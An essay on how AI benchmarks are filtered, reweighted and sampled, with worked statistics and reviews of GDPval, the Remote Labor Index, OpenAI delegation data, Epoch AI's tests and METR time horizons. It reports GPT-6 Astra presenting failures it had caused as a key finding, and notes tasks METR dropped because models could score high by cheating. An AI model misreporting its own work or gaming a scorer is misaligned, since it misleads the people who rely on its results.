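A filter that removes mostly easy items changes the shares of easy and hard items in a test. If it leaves the success rate at each difficulty level unchanged, anyone who knows the original shares can recover the original score by weighting each level's success rate by its original share. The table shows an example with an imaginary model.

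| Difficulty | Success rate | Share of filtered test | Share of original pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| **Overall score** | | **42.5%** | **80%** |

The mix of items can also determine which model ranks first. Suppose a rival model succeeds on 90% of easy items, 70% of medium ones and 35% of hard ones. It leads by 51% to 42.5% on the filtered test but trails by 78.5% to 80% on the original pool.

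Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried the method on three image collections, using the average error of earlier models to measure difficulty. To imitate an adversarial benchmark, they combined randomly chosen images with an equal number of the hardest remaining ones. A small neural network trained on the altered set of clothing pictures scored 57.3% on a test drawn from that set. Reweighting this result to match the original mix gave an estimate of 74.3%, and the network's actual score on the original pictures was 75.1%.

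The method works only if the filtered items at each difficulty level resemble the original items at that level. In one variation, the team took equal numbers of hard pictures from every type of clothing, although some types normally supply more than others. The estimate was then 78.8%, almost 4 points above the actual score of 75.0%.

Hand-written trick questions can violate this condition more severely. Writers design them around a particular weakness, so a model's success rate on trick questions of medium difficulty may differ greatly from its rate on ordinary ones of medium difficulty. If the medium items in the table were trick questions and the model scored only 40% on them, reweighting would give 71% instead of 80%. There may also be no original mix of questions to restore. For example, contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could rework a question until the models failed it, so the finished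 exam is not a subset of an ordinary pool.

Reweighting can't correct the adversary model's success rate either. If the filter kept only items that the model failed, the model's recorded success rate is zero at every level of difficulty, so reweighting the levels still gives zero.

Test makers who kept their discarded questions can correct for selection more simply, without measuring difficulty, by running the model on a random sample of the discards. Suppose they published 300 of 1,000 draft questions and sampled 100 of the other 700. If the model scores 20% on the published questions and 95% on the sample, its estimated score on the whole draft is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 95%, or 72.5%.

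Unfiltered benchmarks also have a mix of difficulty, often one that nobody chose. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 popular benchmarks from the results of models of widely varying strength. In 10 of them, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread.

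Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a wrong mix of item difficulties can distort a comparison. Suppose the gap between two models changes by no more than 2 points over any tenth of the difficulty range. If the items' difficulties are off by an average of a tenth of the range, the measured gap is off by at most 2 points, so a model with a true lead of 3 points would still appear ahead.

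Reweighting can't make up for questions that a benchmark lacks. If a benchmark has no items in some range of difficulty, a model could improve a great deal within that range without any change in its score, however often the testers repeat the test. Sun and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by rewriting existing questions. Adding three items to a benchmark reduced the total width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

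### When a user's tasks differ from the benchmark's

A company choosing an AI system faces the same problem with kinds of task as with levels of difficulty. Gans shows that an organisation's losses exceed the benchmark's exactly when the tasks it uses most are those the system handles worst. For a benchmark that gives equal weight to n categories of task, this can be written as:

user's loss − benchmark loss = Σ (uᵢ − 1/n) × Lᵢ = n × Cov(u, L)

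Here uᵢ is the share of the user's tasks in category i, and Lᵢ is the average loss (such as the error rate) in that category. The covariance Cov(u, L) is positive when the categories the user needs more tend to have higher losses. If the benchmark's weights are unequal, they replace 1/n in the sum.

Suppose a system makes errors on 5% of summaries, 10% of research questions and 30% of spreadsheets. A benchmark that weights the three equally would report an error rate of 15%. That is too low for an accounting firm whose work is 60% spreadsheets, 20% summaries and 20% research, which would see errors on 21% of its tasks. It is too high for a news agency whose work is 60% summaries, 30% research and 10% spreadsheets, which would see errors on 9%.

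*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the source of the bridge comparison, predicts that benchmarks will usually be too optimistic. If users' tasks are spread evenly, a benchmark that counts each gap in an AI's knowledge once understates the average error users see by a factor of 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap sizes divided by their mean. The factor is 1.36 for the bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, and 2 if the AI's knowledge is scattered at random.

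A firm's mix of tasks can change after it buys the system. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which deals with testing robots, gives an example of a robot with success rates of 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% in four kinds of situation. These situations at first make up 60%, 20%, 5% and 15% of its work, and later 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. Overall success falls from 96.2% to about 94.3%, so failures rise by half even though the robot is as good as before in every situation. The operator has to record which tasks came up, because the robot's sensors may not detect the change.

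### Deciding which tasks count

Reweighting works only if every category that matters has some results, but existing benchmarks have almost none for many kinds of work. Filling these gaps requires a new sample of tasks.

The idea is old in psychology. Egon Brunswik (1903–1955) argued for what he called representative design. *Seminatural environments for rodent behavioral testing* explains that under this approach, experimenters should sample the situations in an experiment as well as the subjects. AI researchers rarely do the equivalent. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling of tasks, and 7.0% relied on it alone. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of whatever datasets were readily available.

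The evaluator first defines the target population, the full set of tasks the conclusion is meant to cover. "Tasks that took employees of this firm at least five minutes at a computer in 2026" is clear enough for two people to agree on whether a task belongs, while "office work" is too vague.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to weight tasks equally or by the time they take. Suppose 90 of every 100 tasks take five minutes and the other 10 take five hours, and a system succeeds at 95% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones. It succeeds at 89.5% of all tasks, but its successes account for only 47% of the working time. The first figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know how often the system will fail, and the second to someone who wants to know how much work it could take over.

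Next comes the sampling frame, the actual list from which the evaluator draws tasks. No list matches the target population perfectly.

| Sampling frame | Main advantage | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational task lists | cover work that people don't yet give to AI | unpaid work, new kinds of work and the details of each task |
| Logs of AI use | contain real requests in users' own words | tasks that people don't bring to AI |
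| Freelance markets | have real clients, prices and finished work | jobs that depend on inside knowledge or long cooperation |
| An organisation's own records | match the decision that the organisation has to make | everybody else's work |

The occupational database O\*NET is the most developed list of the first kind. Wang and colleagues identified 5,806 task descriptions in it that involve a computer, from 743 occupations. They combined it with official figures on employment and pay, so an evaluator can weight tasks by the number of people in an occupation or by their total earnings. But an entry such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" describes a type of task, so the evaluator still has to find real accounts that need adjusting, and should choose among them at random too.

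Existing question sets are convenient sampling frames because they come with answers, but their makers chose the questions for other purposes. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME mathematics contest, which doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

### Drawing and running the sample

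A simple random sample gives every task in the frame the same chance of selection, but it is often wasteful because most of the sample will be the most common kind of task. The alternative is to divide the frame into groups, called strata, and decide how many tasks to draw at random from each. Each sampled task then gets a weight equal to the number of tasks in the frame that it represents.

Suppose a firm completes 100,000 tasks a year and can afford to test 400.

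| Stratum | Tasks in the frame | Tasks drawn | Weight of each | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 80,000 | 200 | 400 | 90% |
| Data analysis | 18,000 | 100 | 180 | 70% |
| Contracts | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 40% |

The system succeeds at 290 of the 400 sampled tasks, or 72.5%. This understates its success rate for the firm because the sample contains far too many contracts. Weighting each type of task by its share of the firm's tasks gives an estimated success rate of 0.80 × 90% + 0.18 × 70% + 0.02 × 40%, or 85.4%.

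A simple random sample of 400 would have contained about eight contracts, giving a margin of error of about 34 points for the success rate on contracts. With 100 contracts, it is under 10 points. The extra contracts raise the margin for the overall estimate only slightly, from about 3.5 points to 3.7.

The evaluator should draw the tasks before seeing any AI results. The evaluator can test the instructions and scoring on spare tasks but should keep those tasks out of the sample. Some selected tasks will turn out to be unusable, perhaps because a file is missing. The evaluator should write the rules for replacing them beforehand and report how many were replaced, because quietly swapping out every task that "doesn't work well" is another form of filtering.

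The evaluator should also fix the prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rule in advance. If people are part of the comparison, they should have the same materials and time limits. Graders should not know whether a person or an AI did the work, and they should check the answer key for successes as well as failures. Rechecking the key only when the model fails will correct errors that lower its score but miss those that raise it.

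### How many tasks are enough

For a simple random sample of n tasks and a success rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a system succeeds on 70% of 400 randomly sampled tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 65.5% and 74.5%. Halving the margin takes 1,600 tasks. The size of the target population hardly matters unless the sample includes a large part of it.

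Each subgroup needs its own sample because the margin of error for a subgroup depends only on the tasks sampled from it. If the 400 tasks come from eight departments, 50 from each, the margin for one department is about 12.7 points. To estimate every department's rate to within 4.5 points, the firm would need 400 tasks from each, or 3,200 in all.

Comparing two systems also requires many tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes a calculator for the number of tasks needed to detect a given difference. Detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 75% with 80% probability takes about 1,250 tasks for each system by the standard formula. Giving both systems the same tasks usually reduces this number, because some of the random variation in which tasks are drawn then affects both equally.

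The usual formula for the margin of error can be badly wrong for small groups of tasks. If a system succeeds at all 20 tasks in a category, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true success rate could be as low as about 86%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore advises against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for adding new ones. If a system gives the same results every time, an analyst who treated five runs of 400 tasks as 2,000 independent attempts would report a margin of error of 2 percentage points instead of 4.5. Groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, cause a similar problem. On real benchmarks, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the standard error.

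None of these margins of error corrects for biased selection. The score on a filtered test with 10,000 questions can have a margin of less than 1 point and still differ by 40 points from the success rate in ordinary use.

### What to report

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), an announcement from the US government's standards institute, distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its success rate on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that wider set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A report should state which quantity it estimates and, for generalized accuracy,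 define the wider set.

A single average doesn't show how uneven a system is. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* recommends that evaluators also report how much results vary between categories, or how the system does in its weakest ones. It suggests publishing reweighted scores for a few typical settings, such as office work and coding, and keeping tests of rare but serious failures separate from the average.

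Chance can make a system that performs equally well in every category look jagged, so the measured spread between categories needs a correction. Suppose the eight departments' success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 50 tasks per department and a success rate of 70%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Because variances add, the real standard deviation is about √(10² − 6.5²), or 7.6 points.

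Repeated runs can measure another kind of variation. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set had word problems about simple tables, and the other had questions about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. A user could learn which table questions to avoid, while asking several times would make more sense for the logic questions.

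### Objections

Nobody agrees on what "all tasks" means, so the question "How good is AI at everything?" has no single numerical answer. Sun and colleagues propose an even spread of difficulty as a neutral default when nobody knows which levels matter most. They prove that it is the only mix that never understates the average difference between two models, wherever on the scale that difference lies. Still, the choice of mix can change which model ranks higher. For the two models in the first example, equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items would put the rival ahead by 65% to about 62%, although it trails on the original pool.

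Disagreement about the weights matters less if evaluators publish results for every category, because readers can then apply their own weights. They can also check whether a conclusion depends on the weights. For example, a system that does better than another in every category also does better overall, whatever the weights.

**Lists of tasks reflect present use**, which is a real weakness of usage logs. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes an "abstention trap", in which users try only the tasks they already consider safe and never discover that the system has improved on others. An evaluation based on logs alone would also miss the improvement. Occupational lists are a useful second source, though they will also miss new jobs that AI makes possible.

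An evaluator who drops every task that is difficult to grade will end up with another collection of programming problems, because those are easy to check. It is better to keep the difficult tasks in the sample and count them as ungraded. If 20% of the tasks can't be graded and the system succeeds at 80% of the others, its overall success rate is between 64% and 84%. That range is wide, but reporting only the 80% would hide the uncertainty about the ungraded tasks.

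Testing a system on a random sample of tasks can be expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task in an independent run at its highest setting, so 400 tasks would cost about $10,600, and expert graders could easily cost more. But a small random sample can be more accurate than a large convenient one. A score from 400 random tasks is typically off by about 2 points, while a score from 10,000 tasks will be off by about 10 if their source makes the system look 10 points too good.

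**Published tasks leak into training data.** *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends keeping part of a new benchmark private and adding canary strings, unique text that helps detect whether a model has trained on the data. Random sampling also helps, because the evaluator can draw fresh tasks from the same frame by the same rules. If a model does much better on the old tasks than on the new ones, leakage is a likely reason. Once the new sample is ready, the evaluator can publish the old one so others can check the scoring.

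Rare tasks may matter most. A system that drafts 10,000 harmless letters and then deletes a customer database would still have an excellent average score, and a representative sample of 400 tasks would probably miss the deletion. A deliberate search is more likely to find it, and can also produce a fair estimate of the failure rate if the evaluator knows each task's chance of being selected.

### Searching for failures with known weights

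Suppose 1% of the requests to a system are of a kind that a tester suspects will make it fail. The tester draws 500 requests at random from this kind and 500 from the rest. The system fails on 100 requests in the first group and 1 in the second.

The raw failure rate, which a failure hunter might publish, is 101 in 1,000, or about 10%. Weighted by how common each kind of request is, the estimate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.4%. This tells the tester roughly how often users will meet such failures. The tester also has 101 failures for the developers to study, whereas an ordinary random sample of 1,000 would have turned up about four.

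Half of that 0.4% comes from the one ordinary request that failed, so the estimate would have been 0.2% if that request had succeeded. Because a few failures with large weights can dominate the result, a tester who wants a precise estimate also needs to test enough ordinary requests. Someone who tests only suspicious requests can't estimate the overall failure rate, because they have no chance of finding failures among the other requests.

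Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. Each tested case counts in proportion to P/Q, where P is its probability in real use and Q its probability in the test:

estimated failure rate = average of (1 if the system fails, 0 if it succeeds) × P/Q

The estimate is correct on average, even if Q strongly favours failures, as long as Q is above zero for every case in which the system might fail.

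Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied this to language models that almost never get a school mathematics problem wrong. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size would take 10 million runs with ordinary random sampling. The team generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine problems and found the failures were highly concentrated. For one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue.

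Their program learns which names and numbers tend to cause failures and tests those more often, but it always includes some ordinary versions. In the best case, it matched the precision of random sampling with 156 times fewer runs. It also distinguished between models that would have looked equally good on an ordinary test. When each model answered the same problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, one failed on 0.025% of the versions and another on 0.061%.

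The saving depends on how concentrated the failures are. On a problem that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got wrong 2.6% of the time, with failures spread more widely, the method saved almost nothing. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) addresses the related risk that the tester's guesses about where failures lie are unreliable. It divides the cases into strata, then favours suspicious cases within each, so that bad guesses do less damage.

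By 2021, engineers were already testing driverless cars in ways that both searched for failures and estimated how often they happen. Serious accidents are so rare that measuring a car's safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary simulated driving. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained the other vehicles in a simulation to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments. This greatly reduced the number of test miles needed without biasing the estimate.

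For chatbots and office software, P is usually the hardest part to determine. Kim and colleagues knew it exactly because they had generated the problems themselves and counted every version equally. To estimate how often real users will meet a failure, a tester needs usage logs or some other sampling frame that shows how common each kind of request is. If suspicious requests made up 5% of use instead of 1%, the failure rate estimated from the same 101 failures would be about 1.2% instead of 0.4%.

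## What evaluations built on sampled work have found

No published evaluation draws its tasks at random from all the work people do. A few come closer than ordinary benchmarks because they start from work people do in their jobs, and their makers mostly chose tasks without checking which ones AI would fail.

### Office work judged blind

OpenAI published GDPval in 2025 to test models on work products from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. In each of nine large sectors of the US economy, OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total earnings that are done mainly at a computer. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other members of the occupation score a model by comparing its product with the professional's, without knowing which is which.

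In the 2025 paper, graders rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in about 48% of comparisons. The figure for GPT-5 was about 39%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, it would score 60%. A score of 83% is well above that. But each comparison uses one professional's product, and graders of the same pair often disagreed.

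GDPval leaves out manual work, work that consists of dealing with people, and anything that depends on a company's internal systems. The model gets all its instructions and files at the start, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. The professionals also chose which parts of their work to write up, and probably preferred parts that are easy to explain to a stranger.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that people tracking the best models should test the fields where those models will matter most, because many ordinary tasks don't justify the price. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. That target population is reasonable for an investor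 in AI, but GDPval is more useful to someone who wants to know how well AI does office work in general.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. Much of the work is design, animation, audio and architecture. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files and the freelancer's finished work. Human graders decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

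The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of the 240, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Poor quality was a factor in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete work in 35.7%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, which would be about 99 projects. The margin of error is about 6 points, so chance can't explain either the rise or Fable 5.2's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both have about 21% in Anthropic's table. However, the 41.3% comes from a launch table and was measured at a high effort setting.

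The index leaves out projects that need teamwork or conversation with the client. It also favours humans by including only projects that a freelancer had finished, which makes the human success rate 100% by construction. A random sample of freelance jobs would include some late or unusable work.

The scoring is all or nothing. A promotional video with excellent animation and a misspelt company name might count as a failure, even though someone could fix it in five minutes. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean a client would have to redo the other 58.7% from scratch.

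### Research tasks that staff chose to delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives the company's latest estimates of how often coding agents complete tasks from its researchers' ordinary work, rather than tasks written for a test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

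According to an earlier report in the series, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, OpenAI measured success at that time by having an AI classifier judge the outcome of each task and leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI has since updated its method. If it still leaves out uncertain tasks, and they make up a fifth of the total, the true success rate behind the 46% could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

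Researchers choose which tasks to delegate to agents, and this affects the success rate. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 tasks of a certain length, and agents would succeed at 60% of the 300 routine ones and 10% of the other 700. If researchers delegate 250 routine tasks and 100 of the others, the agents complete 160 of 350, or 46%. If researchers delegated all 1,000, the agents would complete 25%.

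Delegation can also lower the success rate. A researcher may give an agent a problem that no one else has solved, because a failed attempt takes little of the researcher's time. As people come to trust agents, they may give them harder work, so the success rate could stay flat while the agents improve.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't by itself show that agents became more capable. A shift in the mix of tasks could have a large effect. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of them, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in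 either.

The evidence on how delegation has changed is mixed. OpenAI's September report found notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring runs, which would raise the rate. It also found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found a similar trend among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in about half a year. Longer tasks can't lower the rate within a fixed time band, but harder tasks of the same length can.

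According to the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, so the success rates provide little evidence about whether agents can decide what to study. To learn how agents would do on research in general, OpenAI could draw tasks at random from its project records and give them to agents, whether or not researchers would have delegated them.

The figures also lack a human comparison. A new colleague given a four-hour task would often ask a question, which would count as human intervention under this rule. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 25% success rate on code for serving models as a 75% failure rate. But the 75% includes tasks that agents finished with some help, and these may be a large share of it. OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour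 tasks in the previous six months.

### The work of one research organisation

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tested models on its own employees' work, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored each result against a rubric, a list of the requirements for an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to AI.

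Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. This error is more serious than one missed rubric item suggests, because it made a wrong result look like a discovery.

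In the November results from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

A model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still complete no tasks, because passing a task means meeting every requirement. If a task had 20 requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 20 about 2% of the time. In practice the requirements are probably related, since a model that misunderstands a task will fail several at once, which makes complete successes somewhat more common.

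Epoch's task selection includes a small filter against AI. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it means that the finding "no model met the standard on any task" doesn't describe all of Epoch's work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks this way, that finding could stay the same until AI does nearly all of that work.

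The 17-point gap has a wide margin of error because the test used so few tasks. Suppose the November test also used 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error would then be 6 points, and the true gap could be from about 4 to 30 points. Fable 5.2 was probably better at this kind of work, but a test at another organisation might find a much smaller lead, or none.

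Averaging scores into an index can also hide real differences between models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down the overall scores of the previous pair of models, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, so an employer with a lot of code to write could reasonably have preferred it despite its lower overall score.

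### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports ability as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from RE-Bench, on a larger software collection called HCAST, and on 66 new short tasks. The usual calculation can be written as:

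chance of success on a task of length t = σ(β × log₂(H / t))

Here H is the time horizon, σ is the S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task length t doubles. When t equals H, that chance is 50%.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If β were 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at about 80% of five-hour tasks and 94% of one-hour tasks, so a long horizon doesn't make a model dependable on all shorter tasks.

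METR adds longer tasks as models improve, but this doesn't lower the time horizon the way adding hard questions lowers an average score, because the horizon is a position on a scale of difficulty and new tasks at the far end help to locate it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR generally removed or changed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could get a high score by cheating, which are sounder reasons than whether a model passed.

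The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

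The human standard also affects the measured time horizon. METR's analysis averages the times of people who completed a task and ignores those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, which would put a 27-hour horizon at about 35 to 40 hours. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than the intended standard by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimated trend is much more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves.

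*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that collecting better human data by having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Results vary widely even among tasks of similar length. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. The essay also reports that agents had done certain very well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months. The agents' results were imperfect but better than their measured time horizons would suggest. Unlike the browser, which is a showcase, the 14 solved tasks are reported out of a known total.

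In its November update, METR also tested models on tasks without a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers judged new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

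The score of zero for the evaluation designs is striking, but people also propose many useless evaluations. Comparing the two would require the same researchers to judge what share of human proposals are useful, without knowing who wrote them.

### Scoring and human standards as rival explanations

These results look extremely uneven, with some near 80% and one at zero. Much of the range comes from different definitions of success.

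| Evaluation | What counts as success | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | graders prefer the AI's product to a professional's, or call it a tie | 83% (GPT-5.4) |
| Remote Labor Index | the whole project is at least as good as the freelancer's | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks | the agent finishes without human intervention | 46% |
| Epoch AI, by requirement | the work meets one item on the rubric | 82% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
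| Epoch AI, by task | the work meets the full employee standard | 0% (all six models) |

The two Epoch figures describe the same work by Fable 5.2, which scores 82% when each requirement is counted separately and zero when only whole tasks count. A difference between two evaluations that score in different ways therefore can't be read as a difference in ability.

In autumn 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in about 39% of GDPval comparisons but succeeded at only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the reasons for the gap are hard to separate. The freelance projects were generally longer and involved more design and animation, which GPT-5 may have been worse at. They were also judged more strictly, since every part had to be acceptable. To find out how much each factor contributed, the same graders would have to score both sets of work by the same rule.

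Comparisons within one evaluation are safer than comparisons between evaluations. OpenAI's success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code come from one company and one period, and use the same definition of success. The 54-point gap is good evidence that success varies across the work researchers delegate, although it involves only two of many kinds of task, which may differ in length.

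In both Epoch's test and METR's, models do better where success is easy to check than where it takes judgment. Scoring could also explain part of this pattern, because a human judge can object to flaws that an automatic check doesn't test for. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026) summarises evidence that project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Coding would therefore look less like a strength if people graded it as strictly as they grade a research plan. Maintainers also reject some code written by people, so these results should be compared with their acceptance rate for human work.

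I would not expect scoring to explain the whole pattern.

GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the pilot experiment would be a mistake under any scoring rule. Mollick (2026) reports a similar impression of the newer Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He thinks the model's unevenness is no longer a matter of simple errors. His evidence includes a showpiece he asked the model to make, so it can't show how common the remaining gaps are.

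### Do benchmarks overstate or understate performance at work?

Without tools, GPT-5.2 answered only about a third of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, but it scored 70.9% on GDPval, where graders rate office work. Because the exam's questions were adversarially filtered, the model's low score on them would have been a poor predictor of its GDPval score.

Tests with automatic scoring tend to overstate what AI systems can do. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions from an agent that scored 79% on SWE-bench Verified, its rate of acceptable solutions would be about 40%. Epoch's index was similarly weak as a guide to employment, since its two top-ranked models did not meet the employee standard on any task.

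Benchmarks may also overstate how fast AI is improving at work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warns that it may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The Remote Labor Index is a partial counterexample, because its projects need human graders and the best score still rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

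Rankings transfer between samples of work no more reliably than scores do. In November 2026, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, though they called it bad at software engineering. The same model scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Both tests used realistic work, but GDPx sampled specialised fields such as chip design, while Epoch's tasks sampled the daily work of a small research group. A company choosing between the two models would learn more from testing both on 50 randomly chosen tasks of its own than from either ranking.
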